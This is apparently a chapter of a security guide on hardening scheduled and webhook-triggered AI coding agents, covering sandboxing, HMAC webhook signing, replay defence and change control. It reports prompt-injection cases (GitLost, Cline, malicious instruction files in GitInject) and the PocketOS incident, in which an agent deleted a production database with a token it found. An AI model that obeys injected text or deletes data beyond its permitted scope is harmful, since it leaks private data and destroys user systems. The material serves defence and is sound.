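In the nightly job, the agent would start in its own container, behind a firewall that let it contact only approved addresses. The tool gateway and the model proxy would each run in a separate container and hold the keys for outside tools and for the model, respectively. The agent would need compilers and other programs to test an update, but copying them into its container would be slow and require access to more internet addresses. GitHub instead gives the agent read-only access to the machine's files and hides selected folders behind empty ones. It describes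 this as a compromise between security and usefulness.

Suppose the agent finds a new version of a library and prepares a pull request. It has read-only access to GitHub, so it can only place the proposal in a buffer. After the agent stops, a fixed set of checks tests whether the proposal is a permitted type of change and whether the run is within its limit, for example three pull requests. The checks can also remove secrets and unwanted links.

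A separate AI model then checks the proposal for leaked credentials, malicious code and policy breaches. It can read the original prompt and the proposed changes but has no write permissions. If it approves, another job creates the pull request. Each such job has permissions only for its own type of change, so the job that adds labels can't push code. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* also defines a preview mode that simulates changes, which would let the team watch the nightly job for a week before allowing real pull requests.

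With these limits, an agent that goes completely wrong one night could leave the maintainers with three bad pull requests. That is annoying but manageable, unless someone merges one without reading it.

The AI check is weaker than the fixed checks. By default it uses the same kind of model as the agent, with different instructions, so a text that deceives one may deceive the other. Teams can add conventional security scanners. They should also decide what happens if the AI check fails to run. For an unattended job, it is safer to stop the change. In the standard design, no change goes ahead without a verdict of "safe". "Warn mode" is less strict. According to a comment in GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request from the product's own repository, the checking model once produced no result in this mode, and the workflow still created a pull request, with a warning that a person had to review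 it.

GitHub acknowledges a larger gap, which is that the stages can't protect against someone giving a token the wrong permissions or writing an overly permissive configuration. In July 2026, a security company showed how much damage this could do.

### GitLost

Noma Security, an AI security company, disclosed an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that it called GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma tested a workflow that started when an issue was assigned, read the issue and replied with a comment. The workflow could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

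The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a request from a sales executive but contained instructions for the agent. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent read the README files (introductory documents) of one private and one public repository and posted their contents in a public comment. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got past them. The attacker didn't need a password or access to the private repository.

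Most of the controls described above would have made no difference. The agent didn't steal a credential, and a token that expired after 12 minutes would have lasted long enough. Its only change was a comment, which was a permitted type of change and within any reasonable limit. A filter that searches for passwords probably wouldn't stop an ordinary README. Read-only access is risky when the same run can publish what it reads, though it is often treated as harmless.

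Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's security research, blamed a mismatch between the agent's permissions and the source of its input. In *‘GitLost’ Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi lists three ingredients that some people call the "lethal trifecta": access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The triage job can't avoid untrusted text and its comments are public, so the team has to remove its access to sensitive data. If its token had reached only the public repository, the agent would have had nothing private to post, even if it followed the attacker's instructions.

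Responsibility for GitLost is less clear than the headlines suggested. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones by default, and access to other private repositories requires additional authorisation. Somebody must therefore have granted the access that Noma exploited. But people grant such access for ordinary reasons, and the filter's default setting of "all" did not restrict it. An agent might also legitimately receive a vice-president's request for information from another repository.

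The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that GitHub hadn't answered questions from The Register, although it knew Noma planned to publish, and hadn't added a warning that Noma proposed for GitHub's documentation.

The Next Web also wrote that the flaw had no code fix. That is true of prompt injection in general, since no patch can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, but code can still block the route the data took. On 12 July, GitHub merged a change that lets workflow authors opt out of its protections against data flowing from private repositories to public places. Strict mode, which is on by default, rejects a blanket opt-out, so authors have to exempt particular tools by name. The change doesn't mention GitLost, and the gateway's specification already included the protections by then. But the protections address the same weakness, and they work even if the model follows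 the stranger's instructions.

In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra says that a team whose agent can read private repositories in such a workflow should assume that a single well-written GitHub issue could make everything in them public. Many teams would accept this risk for a README but not for their source code.

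### The PocketOS deletion

Detailed public accounts of a scheduled agent causing serious damage are still scarce. GitLost was a researchers' demonstration, and the November attack on GitHub workflows didn't involve an AI agent. One of the best-known cases of real damage, the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026, happened during a coding session, with the person who had started the agent present.

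Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, published an account of the incident. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool, with one of Anthropic's Claude models for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent hit a credential problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file.

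Someone at PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but Railway's system gave it far broader powers, including deleting storage volumes. The agent sent a single request to delete a volume, and Railway carried it out in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume contained the live customer database, and Railway stored the volume's backups in the same place.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote what news reports called a confession. It listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This account may not reveal the actual cause. The access failure is easier to establish, because the token allowed the database to be deleted whatever the agent's reasons were.

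Railway later recovered the data and changed the part of its API that the agent had used, so that deletions there are now delayed. Its web dashboard already delayed deletions, so people using it had more protection than programs using the API.

Having a person present made very little difference, because they had only nine seconds to notice the request, understand it and stop it. A short-lived token with the same powers would have been just as dangerous, since a 12-minute nightly run lasts 80 times as long as that. A token that could manage only domains, or a proxy that refused deletion requests, would have prevented the deletion whether or not anyone was present. Separate backups would have made recovery much easier.

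Damage from an unattended run can go unnoticed for longer. Crane discovered the loss quickly and could contact Railway. If the nightly job deleted something at 02:05, the team might not notice until 09:00, or until Monday if it happened early on a Saturday. A delay before permanent deletion is therefore especially valuable for scheduled work, but it has to be longer than the time that nobody is looking. A 24-hour delay would cover an ordinary night but not a weekend.

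## Checking the event that fires the trigger

When a webhook reports a new issue, the receiving service has to check whether the request came from GitHub and whether the agent may follow instructions in the issue text before it starts the triage agent. Cryptography can settle the request's origin almost completely, but GitHub signs deliveries containing whatever a stranger typed into the issue form, so a valid signature doesn't show that the agent may follow that text.

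A team that uses GitHub Agentic Workflows doesn't have to check where an event came from, because GitHub both detects the event and starts the run. The check matters when another service receives the event, as in Paperclip, or when a team's own relay program passes each issue to Claude Code's API trigger.

### Bearer tokens and signatures

The simplest proof of origin is a bearer token, a secret string that the sender includes with every request. Claude Code's API trigger uses a separate token for each scheduled task. Anthropic displays the token once and limits it to starting that task. Someone who steals the token can start the task with any text until the owner replaces the token, but can't use it to read the repository directly.

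Each request includes the secret token, so any log that stores complete requests also stores the token. The token is not tied to the request body, so an attacker who copies one request can reuse the token with a different body.

A signature made with HMAC, short for hash-based message authentication code, avoids both problems. The sender and receiver share a secret key but never transmit it. The sender calculates a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. For a key K and a message m:

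```
HMAC(K, m) = SHA256((K ⊕ opad) ‖ SHA256((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))
```

SHA256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins two strings and ⊕ XORs them bit by bit. The sender first pads K to 64 bytes, and `opad` and `ipad` are fixed patterns of the same length. The second hash is needed because, with a single hash of the key and message, an attacker who saw one valid tag could calculate another for a longer message that began with the original.

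According to GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries*, GitHub computes its tag from the webhook secret and the payload, and sends it in the `X-Hub-Signature-256` header. The receiver should compute its own tag from the raw body, because parsing and rewriting the JSON may change the spacing and therefore the tag. It should compare the two tags with a constant-time function. An ordinary comparison may stop at the first wrong character, and the response time can then reveal how much of a guessed tag was correct.

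### Replayed requests

A signature doesn't prevent someone from sending the same signed request twice. For the triage job, a replay means a duplicate comment and a second model bill, but a replayed webhook that starts a deployment could do real harm. The usual remedy is to sign the time along with the body:

```
tag = HMAC(K, timestamp ‖ "." ‖ body)
```

The receiver then refuses old timestamps. Glean, a workplace-search company, follows an open specification called Standard Webhooks, which also puts a delivery identifier at the front of the signed string. The specification requires a time limit but lets the receiver choose its length, and the reference libraries use 300 seconds.

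Suppose the team's relay signs a delivery about issue 412 at 14:00:00 with the identifier `evt_412`, and an attacker finds the complete request in a log.

| Time of arrival | Request | Age of timestamp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:02 | Original | 2 seconds | Valid and new, so the run starts and the receiver stores `evt_412` |
| 14:03:00 | Exact copy | 180 seconds | Valid tag, but the receiver already has `evt_412`, so no run |
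| 14:06:00 | Exact copy | 360 seconds | Too old, so no run |
| 14:06:00 | Copy with the timestamp changed to 14:06:00 | 0 seconds | The tag no longer matches, so no run |

Without the stored identifier, the copy at 14:03 would have started a second run, and the attacker could have sent hundreds more before 14:05.

The receiver has to keep identifiers for longer than five minutes. If it accepts timestamps up to five minutes either side of its own clock, a delivery from a sender whose clock runs five minutes fast stays valid for ten minutes. A sender that received no reply may also retry an hour later with a new timestamp, and the receiver recognises the retry by its unchanged identifier. The receiver must check and store the identifier in one atomic step, or two copies that arrive together may both start a run.

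GitHub's tag covers only the payload, so a receiver has no signed delivery time to check. The triage job can use the issue number instead. An issue opens only once, so the relay can ignore a second `opened` event for issue 412.

Paperclip offers four signing modes for webhooks: `bearer` (the default), `hmac_sha256`, `github_hmac` and `none`. Its replay window, which can last from 30 seconds to a full day, applies only to the "timestamped HMAC" mode, but the documentation doesn't make clear which mode that is. It lists the timestamp header under `github_hmac`, but GitHub doesn't send a Paperclip timestamp, so the two HMAC entries may be swapped. A team can find out which mode enforces the window by sending a test request in each mode, signed with a timestamp from ten minutes ago.

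The default mode has no replay window. Paperclip's listed checks on incoming webhooks also don't include a stored delivery identifier, although manual runs accept a key that removes duplicates. In `none` mode, anyone who learns the address can start the agent. Replacing the secret doesn't stop them, because the address stays the same and the server doesn't check the secret.

Rate limits are a useful backstop. Nous Research's *Automated GitHub PR Comments with Webhooks*, a guide to the company's Hermes Agent, sets up a separate secret for each webhook route and a limit of 30 requests a minute. The limit would stop a sudden flood but still allow 43,200 requests a day.

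### A genuine event with a stranger's words

If the tag matches, the timestamp is recent and the identifier is new, the relay has verified that somebody opened issue 412. The issue's title and text are still untrusted, because their author may have created an account an hour ago.

Claude Code's untrusted-data label is one response to this, but with the label, the agent should act on the payload only if the saved prompt mentions it. A prompt such as "Choose labels for the issue in the payload" lets the agent use a stranger's text in a task the team has defined, whereas "Do what the payload asks" would let the stranger define the task.

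The same label covers text that someone types when starting a run by hand. It also helps if a token leaks, because the thief's text arrives marked as data. But the label is itself only text, so it works only if the model follows it. And if the relay sends just an issue number and the agent fetches the issue itself, the issue's text arrives as ordinary fetched content, outside the labelled block.

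The team could instead restrict who can start a run. GitHub records each author's relationship to a repository, such as owner, member, collaborator or contributor, and a workflow can ignore events from authors outside the categories the team chooses. Claude Code's GitHub trigger can also wait until a pull request has a particular label, which a maintainer adds.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) notes that GitHub reports members of an organisation as contributors if they keep their membership private. A role filter that admits only members therefore turns away some staff. If the team adds contributors to fix this, the filter also admits outsiders who once had a spelling correction merged. Neither version helps much with the triage job, which has to handle strangers' issues.

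### The Cline incident

Cline makes an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow much like the example's triage job, in which Claude read and responded to each new issue. They let any GitHub user start it, gave the agent a shell and inserted each issue's title directly into the prompt. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of what followed, Rizwan (2026) compares this to giving every GitHub user shell access.

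The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not push code or see the credentials for publishing releases. However, Willison (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that it shared a file cache with the nightly release workflow, which did have those credentials. Someone who took control of the triage job could leave altered files in the cache, and the release job would load them when it ran at about 02:00 UTC.

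A timer started the release job, so it had no payload to check. A stranger's text could still reach it through files left by another job. The example team's triage and update jobs also share a repository, and they need separate caches for the same reason.

The security researcher Adnan Khan gives the timeline in his own post, also called *Clinejection*. He reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up three times but received only an automatic ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes, 39 days after his first report.

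Cline then replaced its publishing credentials, but its staff deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens and concluded they were done. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

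The new version differed from the last one only in a script that installed OpenClaw, another open-source agent, on the user's computer. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the version. Automated builds also download packages, so the number of people affected is unknown.

StepSecurity, the security company where Likhith works, noticed the release after 14 minutes because it came from a user account and had no signed proof of its origin. Earlier versions had come from GitHub Actions with that proof. Cline had already adopted this safer way to publish but had left the old token working.

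Rizwan calls the added software, OpenClaw, benign, but Likhith calls it dangerous because it runs permanently in the background, can use the terminal and can read the whole disk. OpenClaw isn't malware, but each of the 4,000 downloads could have installed an agent that nobody asked for, and the person with the token could have published something far worse.

How the token leaked is less certain than many retellings suggest. Khan found strange failures in the nightly release runs between 31 January and 3 February that look like cache tampering, and he considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in. Rizwan also attributes the theft to that workflow. Neither identifies an issue containing the attacker's instructions.

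Afterwards, Cline removed its AI triage and said that any future version would be read-only and have no shell. It stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and it now publishes to npm only with short-lived credentials. Staff who replace a credential must test that the old one has stopped working, which would have caught the mistake on 9 February.

### What happens when an attack arrives

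Cline's setup was unusually permissive, and more typical ones may do better. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested eleven attack scenarios on five GitHub workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times. For each run, their software created a new repository with a working copy of the workflow, planted the attack, set off the event, examined what the agent had done and deleted the repository.

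The attacks were meant to extract credentials, reveal private repositories, make a code reviewer miss a flaw, or run up the model bill. The researchers tested 23 combinations of attack and workflow, and 15 worked against at least one model. All four providers had at least one serious failure.

Isbarov and colleagues used live workflows because simulated ones gave misleading results. On 69 matched tests, 14 attacks succeeded in the live workflows. AgentDojo, a widely used simulator, missed ten of them, and two others, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14. In a simulator, a command that looks for a stored credential finds nothing because the simulated machine has none. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that real sandboxes or network rules would have blocked. The researchers chose many of the tests because they depended on a real machine, so these figures are weak evidence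 about simulators in general. Still, they are a good reason for a team to test its triage job in a disposable repository.

The most troubling result involved instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents read to learn a project's conventions and treat as guidance from its owners. A workflow that reviews a pull request usually loads the proposed version of the project. If an outsider's pull request adds an instruction file, the agent may follow that file while reviewing the pull request, before anyone has merged it.

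In one test, a pull request added a security check that used an ordinary comparison for secret tokens instead of a constant-time one, a mistake that webhook receivers also have to avoid. Claude reviewed the code with an added `CLAUDE.md` containing a note that a separate team handled such comparisons, and it didn't mention the flaw. When the researchers removed the file, Claude reported the flaw.

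The same instructions usually failed when they appeared in the pull request's description. Of nine models tested, six resisted every attempt to steal data or sway a review through a description or an issue. Only Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks that arrived in an instruction file. The other seven followed both, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Google model in the test. Teaching models to distrust descriptions doesn't stop attacks through instruction files, because the software around the model has already presented the file as trustworthy.

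These results have limits. An attack that failed in all five attempts could still work up to 43% of the time. The researchers also switched Google's workflow to a trigger that gives outsiders' pull requests access to secrets, an option that Google documents with a warning. Some of the tested models are now several releases old.

As a general remedy, Isbarov and colleagues propose keeping every agent-configuration file from an untrusted branch away from the agent. The version they tested deleted Markdown files before the review. A list of agent-configuration files soon goes out of date because providers keep adding new kinds. These files still need review before anyone merges them into the main branch.

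### How often attacks arrive

Nakibly and Babo looked for real attacks. They searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for text that an agent would read but a person wouldn't see. For example, GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that reads the raw text receives them. The researchers filtered the results with two AI models, then reviewed 5,251 items by hand.

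They found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Most of the other hidden text addressed to AI was harmless, such as a project's notes for its own agents.

Both studies can be right because they measure different things. GitInject measures whether an attack succeeds once it arrives, and the search measures how often one arrives. The example team's expected number of successful attacks depends on both:

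```
successes per year = items per year × share that are attacks × share that succeed
```

The team receives 20 issues a day, or 7,300 a year. At the average rate, it would see one hidden attack roughly every 455 years.

The rate of attacks varies widely between projects around that average. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted agents that maintainers ran for triage, code review or automated builds, and 19 were in repositories belonging to six large technology companies. Nine named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attackers had studied the workflow first. Google's Gemini CLI project received four attacks between March and August. Their item numbers run from 21,573 to 28,901, a span of about 7,300 items, which is roughly the team's yearly total. Measuring from the first attack to the last slightly overstates the project's rate, but the rate is still more than a thousand times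 the average.

One of the four looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. It contained a hidden instruction, presented as maintenance, for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy a GitHub token somewhere it might leak from.

The search also excluded some kinds of attack, so one in 3.3 million is a minimum. It counted only hidden text, so it would have missed the visible issue title in Khan's demonstration against Cline, and it didn't cover the instruction files in GitInject.

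The two studies agree about text in issues and pull requests, which both cover. Nakibly and Babo tested the 43 attacks on five current models with simulated tools. Four never complied. The smallest and fastest, GPT-5.6 Luna, complied fully or partly with eight attacks (19%), seven of which targeted triage agents. This matters because teams often choose a small, cheap model for a job that runs on every new issue. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four that never complied, returned no answer in 22 cases, which blocked the attack but left the issue without labels.

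When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model carried out an attack. The team's relay could easily add that filter, but it would also delete any hidden notes that the project's own tools use. Nakibly and Babo suggest removing hidden text only when outsiders wrote it. They also warn against letting a model's verdict alone open a security gate, since some attackers told the triage agent to report that an issue had passed.

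In November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, including some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could read an attack months after the event that delivered it.

### Approval before each run

GitHub can hold a workflow that an outside contributor has triggered until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer refuses, the agent never starts, so it can't leak a credential, miss a flaw or spend money. Isbarov and colleagues left this option out of their tests because it changes the service. Once a maintainer approves the run, the agent reads the same text with the same powers as it would without the approval step.

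Approval also depends on what the maintainer looks at. On GitHub's website, the Gemini CLI attack would have looked like a normal bug report. A useful approval step has to show the raw text and any instruction files that the contribution changes.

Automatic protections cost some automation too. Isbarov and colleagues measured several of them against nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks:

| Protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that worked |
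|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the checkout token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files before the run | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Those three measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line of configuration and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to do it. The author filter had a perfect score, but every attack in the set came from an outsider, so the tests don't show whether it would stop an insider. Removing the agent's ability to merge code didn't stop any of the nine attacks from reaching its original goal, because the agent's review can still mislead a person into merging the code.

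One of the two attacks that still worked against the combined measures runs up the victim's bill by making the agent do a lot of work. In a test with Claude Opus 4.7, a very long pull request cost the victim $1.11 when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, which is a nuisance but not a serious loss. A spending cap would limit the loss and cost less than having a person approve every run.

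For the triage job, approval probably isn't worth the time it takes. If checking the raw text of each issue takes one minute, 20 issues a day take about 120 hours a year, and an issue filed on Friday night waits until Monday for its labels. An agent that can only add a few labels and one comment, with no shell, private data or shared cache, doesn't justify that much attention. Approval makes more sense for a workflow that runs an outsider's code or loads an outsider's instruction files, and for a prominent project that attackers are likely to study.

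Cline told Khan that its production releases already required a maintainer's approval. But the nightly job's npm token could publish to the same package, so anyone who held it could publish without approval. Before adding an approval step, a team should check which other jobs hold credentials that would let them bypass it.

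## Controlling changes to trigger definitions

Checks on incoming events don't protect a team from a bad edit to the trigger itself. Anyone who can edit the nightly job's prompt can redirect an agent that already has working credentials, without forging a webhook or stealing a token. Most edits will be honest attempts to improve the job, but some of these will also go wrong.

### What counts as a change

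In the SP 800-53 catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, control CM-3 covers configuration changes. It requires each organisation to decide and document which types of change need approval. For a trigger, the list should include everything that can alter a run:

| Part of the definition | A change the team might make |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Tell the nightly job to repair failing tests |
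| Timing | Run every hour instead of every night |
| Event filter | Triage edited issues as well as new ones |
| Model | Use a smaller, cheaper model for triage |
| Tools | Add web search |
| Permissions | Let the agent read pull requests |
| Network access | Allow downloads from a new site |
| Shared instruction files | Add a testing rule to `AGENTS.md` |
| Agent memory | Keep a note that one library always breaks the build |

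Some of these can change without anyone opening the trigger. A Claude Code task takes its network rules from a cloud environment, and an edit to that environment affects every task that uses it, starting with the task's next run. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a workflow can import settings from shared files. According to GitHub's *Compilation Process*, the compiler combines the permitted internet addresses from all of them. Adding an address to a shared file therefore widens the network access of every workflow that imports the file, once someone recompiles those workflows.

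Agent memory is the hardest part to control because the agent writes it. GitHub can save a folder of notes at the end of one run and restore it at the start of the next. If the triage and nightly jobs shared notes, a less trusted agent could store data that a more trusted run later uses. GitHub calls this "cache poisoning", and Cline's shared cache had the same weakness. Nobody will review every note, but the team can give each job its own memory, clear it regularly, and require approval before enabling memory for a job.

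### A small edit with a large effect

Suppose a few outdated tests keep blocking harmless updates. Dana changes one line of the nightly prompt:

```diff
- If a test fails after an update, leave that library at its old version.
+ If a test fails after an update, fix the test.
```

She wants the agent to correct the outdated tests, but it may also weaken a test that has found a real fault. Every test in the pull request then passes, and a maintainer who trusts that result merges a broken library. The agent's permissions haven't changed. It could always propose edits to test files, but the old prompt gave it no reason to.

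In the same week, a colleague adds a permission:

```diff
  permissions:
    contents: read
+   pull-requests: read
```

This edit lets the agent read pull requests. GitHub's *Editing Workflows* classes it as the security-sensitive edit because it changes the settings that need recompiling, even though the agent's behaviour hardly changes. The prompt does not instruct the agent to read pull requests, and anyone can already read them in a public repository.

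GitHub's distinction makes sense for the worst case, because giving an agent direct write access to code would matter more than almost any change to its prompt. On an ordinary night, though, the prompt determines most of what the agent does within its permissions, and a review process that covered only permissions would miss Dana's edit.

### From proposal to rollback

Dana should propose her edit in a pull request that shows the old and new wording and gives her reason. CM-3 requires the organisation to consider the security and privacy effects of each proposal, approve or reject it, and document the decision. An optional enhancement, CM-3(1), requires the organisation to block a change until it has the required approvals, which a branch protection rule can do.

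The team then tests the edit. CM-3(2) requires testing before a change is final, and CM-4(1) adds a separate test environment. A disposable copy of the repository, with one outdated test and one broken library, would show how the agent interprets "fix the test". One run isn't enough because the model may act differently each time. If the new prompt produces a bad result in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing at least one bad result in n independent test runs is:

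```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If p is 10%, five test runs have only a 41% chance of revealing the problem. Reaching 95% takes 29 runs, about as many as the nightly job makes in a month. At 12 minutes each, the 29 runs take just under six hours, or less if several run at once.

Someone other than Dana should review the edit. AC-5, the control on separation of duties, divides responsibilities so that one person can't easily abuse their authority without an accomplice. A stricter option, CM-5(4), requires two qualified people to approve and implement a change. A second reader also helps when everyone is honest, because Dana will read "fix" the way she meant it, while a colleague might ask what else the word would allow the agent to do. The colleague could suggest letting the agent change a test only when the library's release notes explain the new behaviour, and requiring it to list every changed test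 in the pull request.

CM-5 limits who can make changes and allows organisations to restrict changes to set times. Morning is the better time to edit trigger definitions, although administrators often update servers at night, when few people are using them. If a maintainer merges an edit at 10:00 and starts a run by hand, people can examine the result straight away, whereas a prompt merged at 17:00 without a manual run would first run at 02:00 with nobody watching.

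CM-2(3) requires the organisation to keep earlier versions so that it can roll back changes. If the definition is a file in Git, the team reverts the commit. Paperclip's *Routine Commands* describes a similar feature that restores an old version by copying it into a new revision. Restoring the prompt doesn't repair tests that the agent has already weakened, close its pull requests or delete notes it saved in memory. Someone has to find and reverse those effects separately.

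Some changes can't wait for a reviewer. CM-3 also covers unscheduled changes, so an emergency edit still needs a record and a later review. One workable rule lets any maintainer acting alone pause a trigger or remove its access, but requires two people to turn it back on or expand its access. Missing one night of dependency updates does little harm. Pausing an agent that watches for intruders is riskier, so the pause should at least alert a second person immediately.

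NIST wrote these controls for computer systems in general. It plans versions for single agents and for groups of agents, but the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI when it was last updated on 20 October 2026. For now, teams have to adapt the general controls themselves.

### Switching off many triggers at once

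An off switch for each trigger is enough when the team knows which trigger is at fault. If someone has damaged an instruction file that dozens of agents share, the company may need to stop all of those agents before it investigates.

Anthropic's company-wide switch for Claude Code stops existing tasks and prevents members from creating new ones. For routine use, Enterprise customers that manage access with custom roles also have a less restrictive option: they can limit scheduled tasks to certain roles.

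Paperclip's `routines disable-all` command pauses every active routine in one company. It works only on a local installation, because it writes directly to the local database. On a remote server, an administrator has to pause the routines one by one. No command turns all the routines back on, and the summary from `disable-all` gives only the number it paused. Routines that were already paused then have the same status as the rest, so an administrator should save a list of the active routines before running the command.

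GitHub offers an automatic alternative, `stop-after`, which sets a deadline after which a workflow no longer runs its agent. With a 30-day deadline, the nightly job would stop unless somebody renewed it. Renewal is a nuisance for a job that works well, but the deadline also stops triggers that everyone has forgotten. A six-month deadline would probably suit this team better.

### Reviewed files and web forms

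A GitHub workflow definition is a file, so Dana's edit can go through the same pull-request review as code. The compiler also validates the settings and pins each outside action, a reusable piece of workflow code, to an exact version.

But keeping a file in a repository doesn't guarantee that anyone reviews it. Authors can edit the instructions in a browser, and if Dana can commit directly to the main branch, an edit at 01:55 can affect the run at 02:00. The team needs a branch rule that requires another person's approval, with no bypass for administrators. It should cover the Markdown source, the compiled file, imported settings and shared instructions such as `AGENTS.md`.

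The compiled file is long and tedious to review. Its warning against manual edits is only a comment, so someone could change the compiled settings and leave the readable source untouched. GitHub checks at the start of each run that the compiled file is up to date, but the team can add a stronger check by recompiling the source in every pull request and comparing the result with the committed file.

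To change a Claude Code task, Dana opens a form, edits the prompt and clicks "Save changes". Anthropic doesn't describe a step where a colleague approves the edit. Creating, replacing or deleting the task's API token takes effect even if Dana doesn't save the form.

A company can separate duties to some extent. Only an owner of the company account can change the network access of an environment that the whole organisation shares, so Dana can't add a website to it. But she can switch the task to her own environment with different rules.

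The team could also keep the detailed instructions in a reviewed repository file and save a one-line prompt telling Claude to follow it. Each run normally starts from the repository's default branch, so the next run would use the latest approved version. Dana could still replace that line, and the form would still control the schedule, model and connectors. This arrangement is good at catching mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a determined insider.

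Trigger definitions edited in a web form can also be reviewed. Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents* recommends that companies let only moderators publish agents, which makes publication the approval step. Glean has no separate approval screen. Administrators also choose which tools can make changes without a user's confirmation.

Review is especially important in Glean's design because other people can subscribe to an agent, and each subscriber's scheduled runs use that subscriber's access. An author's edit can therefore change what the agent does with a colleague's access. After certain changes, Glean turns off existing subscriptions until each subscriber reactivates the agent. Subscriptions stay active after edits that Glean considers routine, including a new default value for an input field. This may be too permissive, because if the field holds the name of a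 repository or a recipient, a new default could redirect the whole job.

### What projects change

In *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (September 2026), Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues measured how public projects write and edit GitHub's agent workflows. They searched GitHub for compiled workflows, kept repositories with at least ten stars and traced each workflow to its Markdown source. After removing empty and non-English files, they had 1,248 files from 276 repositories. The edits they studied date from July 2025 to August 2026.

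To study maintenance, they followed 43 repositories containing files whose first and last edits were at least 120 days apart. They analysed 8,575 changes, counting a commit once for each workflow file it altered:

| Part of the file that changed | Share of changes |
|---|---|
| Settings only | 44.8% |
| Instructions only | 37.8% |
| Both | 17.3% |

A process that reviewed only settings would have missed about 3,240 of these changes. Settings-only edits rose from 36.7% of changes in the first month to 71.7% in the fourth. Khelifi and colleagues suggest that projects may keep adjusting schedules, permissions and tools after the task has settled. They also found that a third of the edits that changed a file's content, like Dana's, left its number of lines the same, so an alarm based on file size in lines would miss them.

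The selection favours workflows that people keep maintaining, so abandoned ones are underrepresented. The study also doesn't establish whether anyone other than the author read an edit, how carefully they read it, or whether the agent worked better afterwards. It doesn't cover private company repositories, where habits may differ.

Of the 365 projects with compiled workflows, 108 (29.6%) generated at least one from a source file in another repository. In those projects, outsiders can change an agent's instructions, and the change can enter the workflow the next time someone recompiles it. Khelifi and colleagues advise treating the source as an external dependency. The team should record the exact version it uses and read any new version before compiling it.

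Two of the researchers also labelled the instructions in a random sample of files. Of the 288 files they could label, 27 (9.4%) addressed prompt injection, while 18.1% told the agent to use or update memory between runs. Workflows whose instructions didn't address prompt injection may still have been protected by settings that restrict permissions, network access and writes, which the researchers didn't label. Some workflows may also read nothing from outsiders.

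One project in the study instructed its agent to post no more than one comment and enforced the same limit in its settings. If a maintainer later changes only the instructions to allow three comments, the mismatch is confusing but safe, because the settings still prevent the agent from posting more than one.

### Agents that create or edit triggers

In Claude Code, a user can type `/schedule` and describe a task in ordinary language. Claude asks the user about the schedule, repositories and prompt, then saves the task. The command doesn't work inside a cloud session, so an unattended run can't use it to schedule more work.

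In Paperclip, an agent can create, edit and run routines assigned to itself, but it can't manage another agent's routines or reassign its own. Board users, the people in charge of a Paperclip company, can manage any agent's routines if they have permission to assign that agent's work.

This rule prevents the triage agent from rewriting the nightly agent's job, but it doesn't prevent the nightly agent from rewriting its own. Under Paperclip's access rules, the nightly agent could change its schedule to hourly, edit its instructions or add a webhook that requires no signature. A prompt injection could then outlast the run in which it happened, because the misled agent could save the attacker's instructions in its routine and follow them every night.

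In effect, the agent proposes, approves and carries out the same change, a combination AC-5 warns against for people. Revision history helps a team reverse the edit once someone notices it. It would be safer to require a board user's approval whenever an agent changes its own instructions, timing or triggers.

GitHub's defaults are stricter. According to its *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, the system refuses an agent's proposed code change if it touches agent instructions, package manifests, the `.github` folder or several other protected locations. This precaution is sensible because GitInject found that agents often obey malicious instruction files.

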